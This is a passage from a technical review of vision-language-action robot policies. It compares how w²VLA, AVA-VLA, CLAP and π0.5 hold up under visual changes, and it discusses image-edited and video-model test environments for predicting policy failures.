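A policy that always chooses the right object but performs the wrong skill earns one point in three, or 33%. OTTER and π0.5 score close to this, and in most cases they made this mistake. They had learned to link objects to skills, such as bananas to moving backwards. The demonstrations alone couldn't rule out this link because object and skill always occurred together, just as the red mugs were always hard to grasp. w²VLA's design adds the missing assumption that an object's identity shouldn't determine the skill.

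Tsagkas and colleagues trained all the policies on the same demonstrations and gave OTTER the same vision-language encoder and number of training steps as w²VLA. They froze π0.5's vision-language model because fine-tuning all of π0.5 overfitted badly. But they hid visual features during training only for w²VLA, not for either baseline. In one scene, w²VLA scored 58.3% on swapped pairs without this hiding, compared with 25.0% for OTTER and 27.8% for π0.5. With the hiding but with the skill applied before the location, it scored 55.6%. The full version scored 94.4%. The separation seems to help by itself, but the large gain requires both hiding the features and applying the location before the skill.

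The heatmap shows where a mug is but gives little information about its shape. This is enough for pushing the mug backwards, but a precise grasp also depends on the width of the handle. With unfamiliar objects, w²VLA still performed the requested skill every time, but task completion fell by 16.7 percentage points. The failures occurred when a new shape required a different movement, such as picking up a mug after learning to pick up a bottle. Explicitly separating the object from the skill can thus prevent a policy from confusing the two, but still miss the details that matter for grasping.

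On LIBERO-Plus in June 2026, w²VLA succeeded in 69.7% of trials and π0.5 in 84.6%, even though w²VLA received exact object locations from the simulator. It was given these because some simulated objects don't look like their names. Except under image noise, w²VLA was little or no better than π0.5 at ignoring visual changes. New backgrounds reduced w²VLA's success by 1.1 points and π0.5's by 1.7, while new lighting reduced w²VLA's by 1.6 points and π0.5's by only 0.8. Image noise lowered w²VLA's success by 0.5 points and π0.5's by about 10.

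Moving the camera reduced w²VLA's success from 88.6% to 9.8%, because the policy had learned from only one viewpoint how heatmap positions correspond to arm movements. The comparison with π0.5 is uneven, since w²VLA trains 56 million parameters and has no robot pretraining, while π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters and extensive robot pretraining. Still, the results don't suggest that a large policy needs a separate "where" signal to ignore backgrounds.

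A softer approach keeps the whole image but weights its parts differently. *AVA-VLA* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a module to OpenVLA-OFT that calculates these weights from the instruction, the current image and a summary of previous steps. In results from November 2025, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6% to 74.7% when each group of tasks had its own policy. With one policy for all tasks, it rose from 67.9% to 70.1%, but success with changed backgrounds fell from 91.0% to 88.9%.

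The weights identify useful parts of the image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the 70% of image pieces with the lowest weights, success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 98.0% to 97.3%. But the robustness gain may have other causes, because AVA-VLA also adds memory of earlier steps and starts from an already trained OpenVLA-OFT model, which it trains for another 40,000 steps. With equal training, AVA-VLA succeeded 98.3% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 96.8%, but this comparison covered only the original tasks.

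### Separating actions from scenery in human videos

Explicit separation can also help prepare training data. Videos of people handling objects are plentiful, but they don't record robot actions. *CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) infers an action from two video frames. An encoder splits the difference between the frames into an action-relevant part and an action-irrelevant part, such as a change in the background. The two parts together must predict the features of the later frame.

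CLAP uses robot recordings to learn what belongs in the action-relevant part. On these recordings, a contrastive loss pulls that part towards an encoding of the robot's actual movement and away from encodings of other movements. A penalty on the size of the irrelevant part discourages the encoder from putting useful information there. CLAP then uses the action-relevant part to label the human videos and trains a VLA on these labels and on robot demonstrations. The VLA still receives the whole image, so it has to learn to ignore the background.

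In a real-robot task of putting a doll in a box and then closing the lid, CLAP averaged 70.0% on the lid-closing step under changed conditions, compared with 56.7% for π0.5. The changes were a patterned tablecloth, different lighting, and a new target object or added distractors. Each condition appears to have had ten attempts, so these averages would amount to 21 successes in 30 for CLAP and 17 for π0.5. On the earlier step of picking up the doll and placing it in the box, both models averaged 76.7%.

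Most of the difference in closing the lid was also present in the original setting, where CLAP closed it in 70% of attempts and π0.5 in 60%. The changed conditions did not lower CLAP's success rate, and they lowered π0.5's by about 3 percentage points, or one attempt in 30. This is very weak evidence that CLAP's separation made the policy more robust.

The comparison doesn't control for the vision-language model or the training data either. CLAP's pretraining included 27,000 demonstrations on the type of robot used in the test. Zhang and colleagues ablated parts of CLAP on other tasks, where the full version averaged 60.0%. Removing the contrastive loss reduced the average to 53.8%, and removing the human videos reduced it to 47.5%. These results support learning from human videos and aligning them with robot actions. But no ablation removes the action-irrelevant part, so its separate contribution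 is unknown.

### Test environments from image and video models

Image-editing models can create test environments without a simulator. They can replace the tablecloth or add a bowl in a recorded camera image, and researchers can then compare the policy's actions on the original and edited images. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses such edits, together with a detector that scores how unusual each edited image is for a particular policy, to predict where that policy will fail.

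A single edited image can't show whether a grasp would succeed. A video model can predict the images that would follow each of the robot's actions, so the policy can attempt the whole task in the predicted video. Google DeepMind has evaluated its Gemini Robotics policies this way, using a world model based on its video generator Veo. The test depends on how accurately the video model predicts physics. If it shows a mug rising with the gripper when the finger wouldn't have fitted through the handle, the test counts a failure as a success.

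Neither editing an image nor predicting a video requires a distance between environments. Someone can ask for "a red tablecloth" or "a narrower handle" without specifying which is the larger change. A detector's score is closer to a distance, but it measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy, not how much two environments differ for the task. Eva-VLA limits each simulator setting, but within those limits its search penalizes large changes no more than small ones. Goel and colleagues limit how far points on an object may move, which does define a distance, but only between shapes.

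One could use the policy's own visual features to measure the distance between generated environments. This would be convenient, but the measure would miss any differences that the features miss. If the features hardly respond to handle width, an environment with a mug that the robot can grasp and one with a mug that it can't would count as nearly the same.
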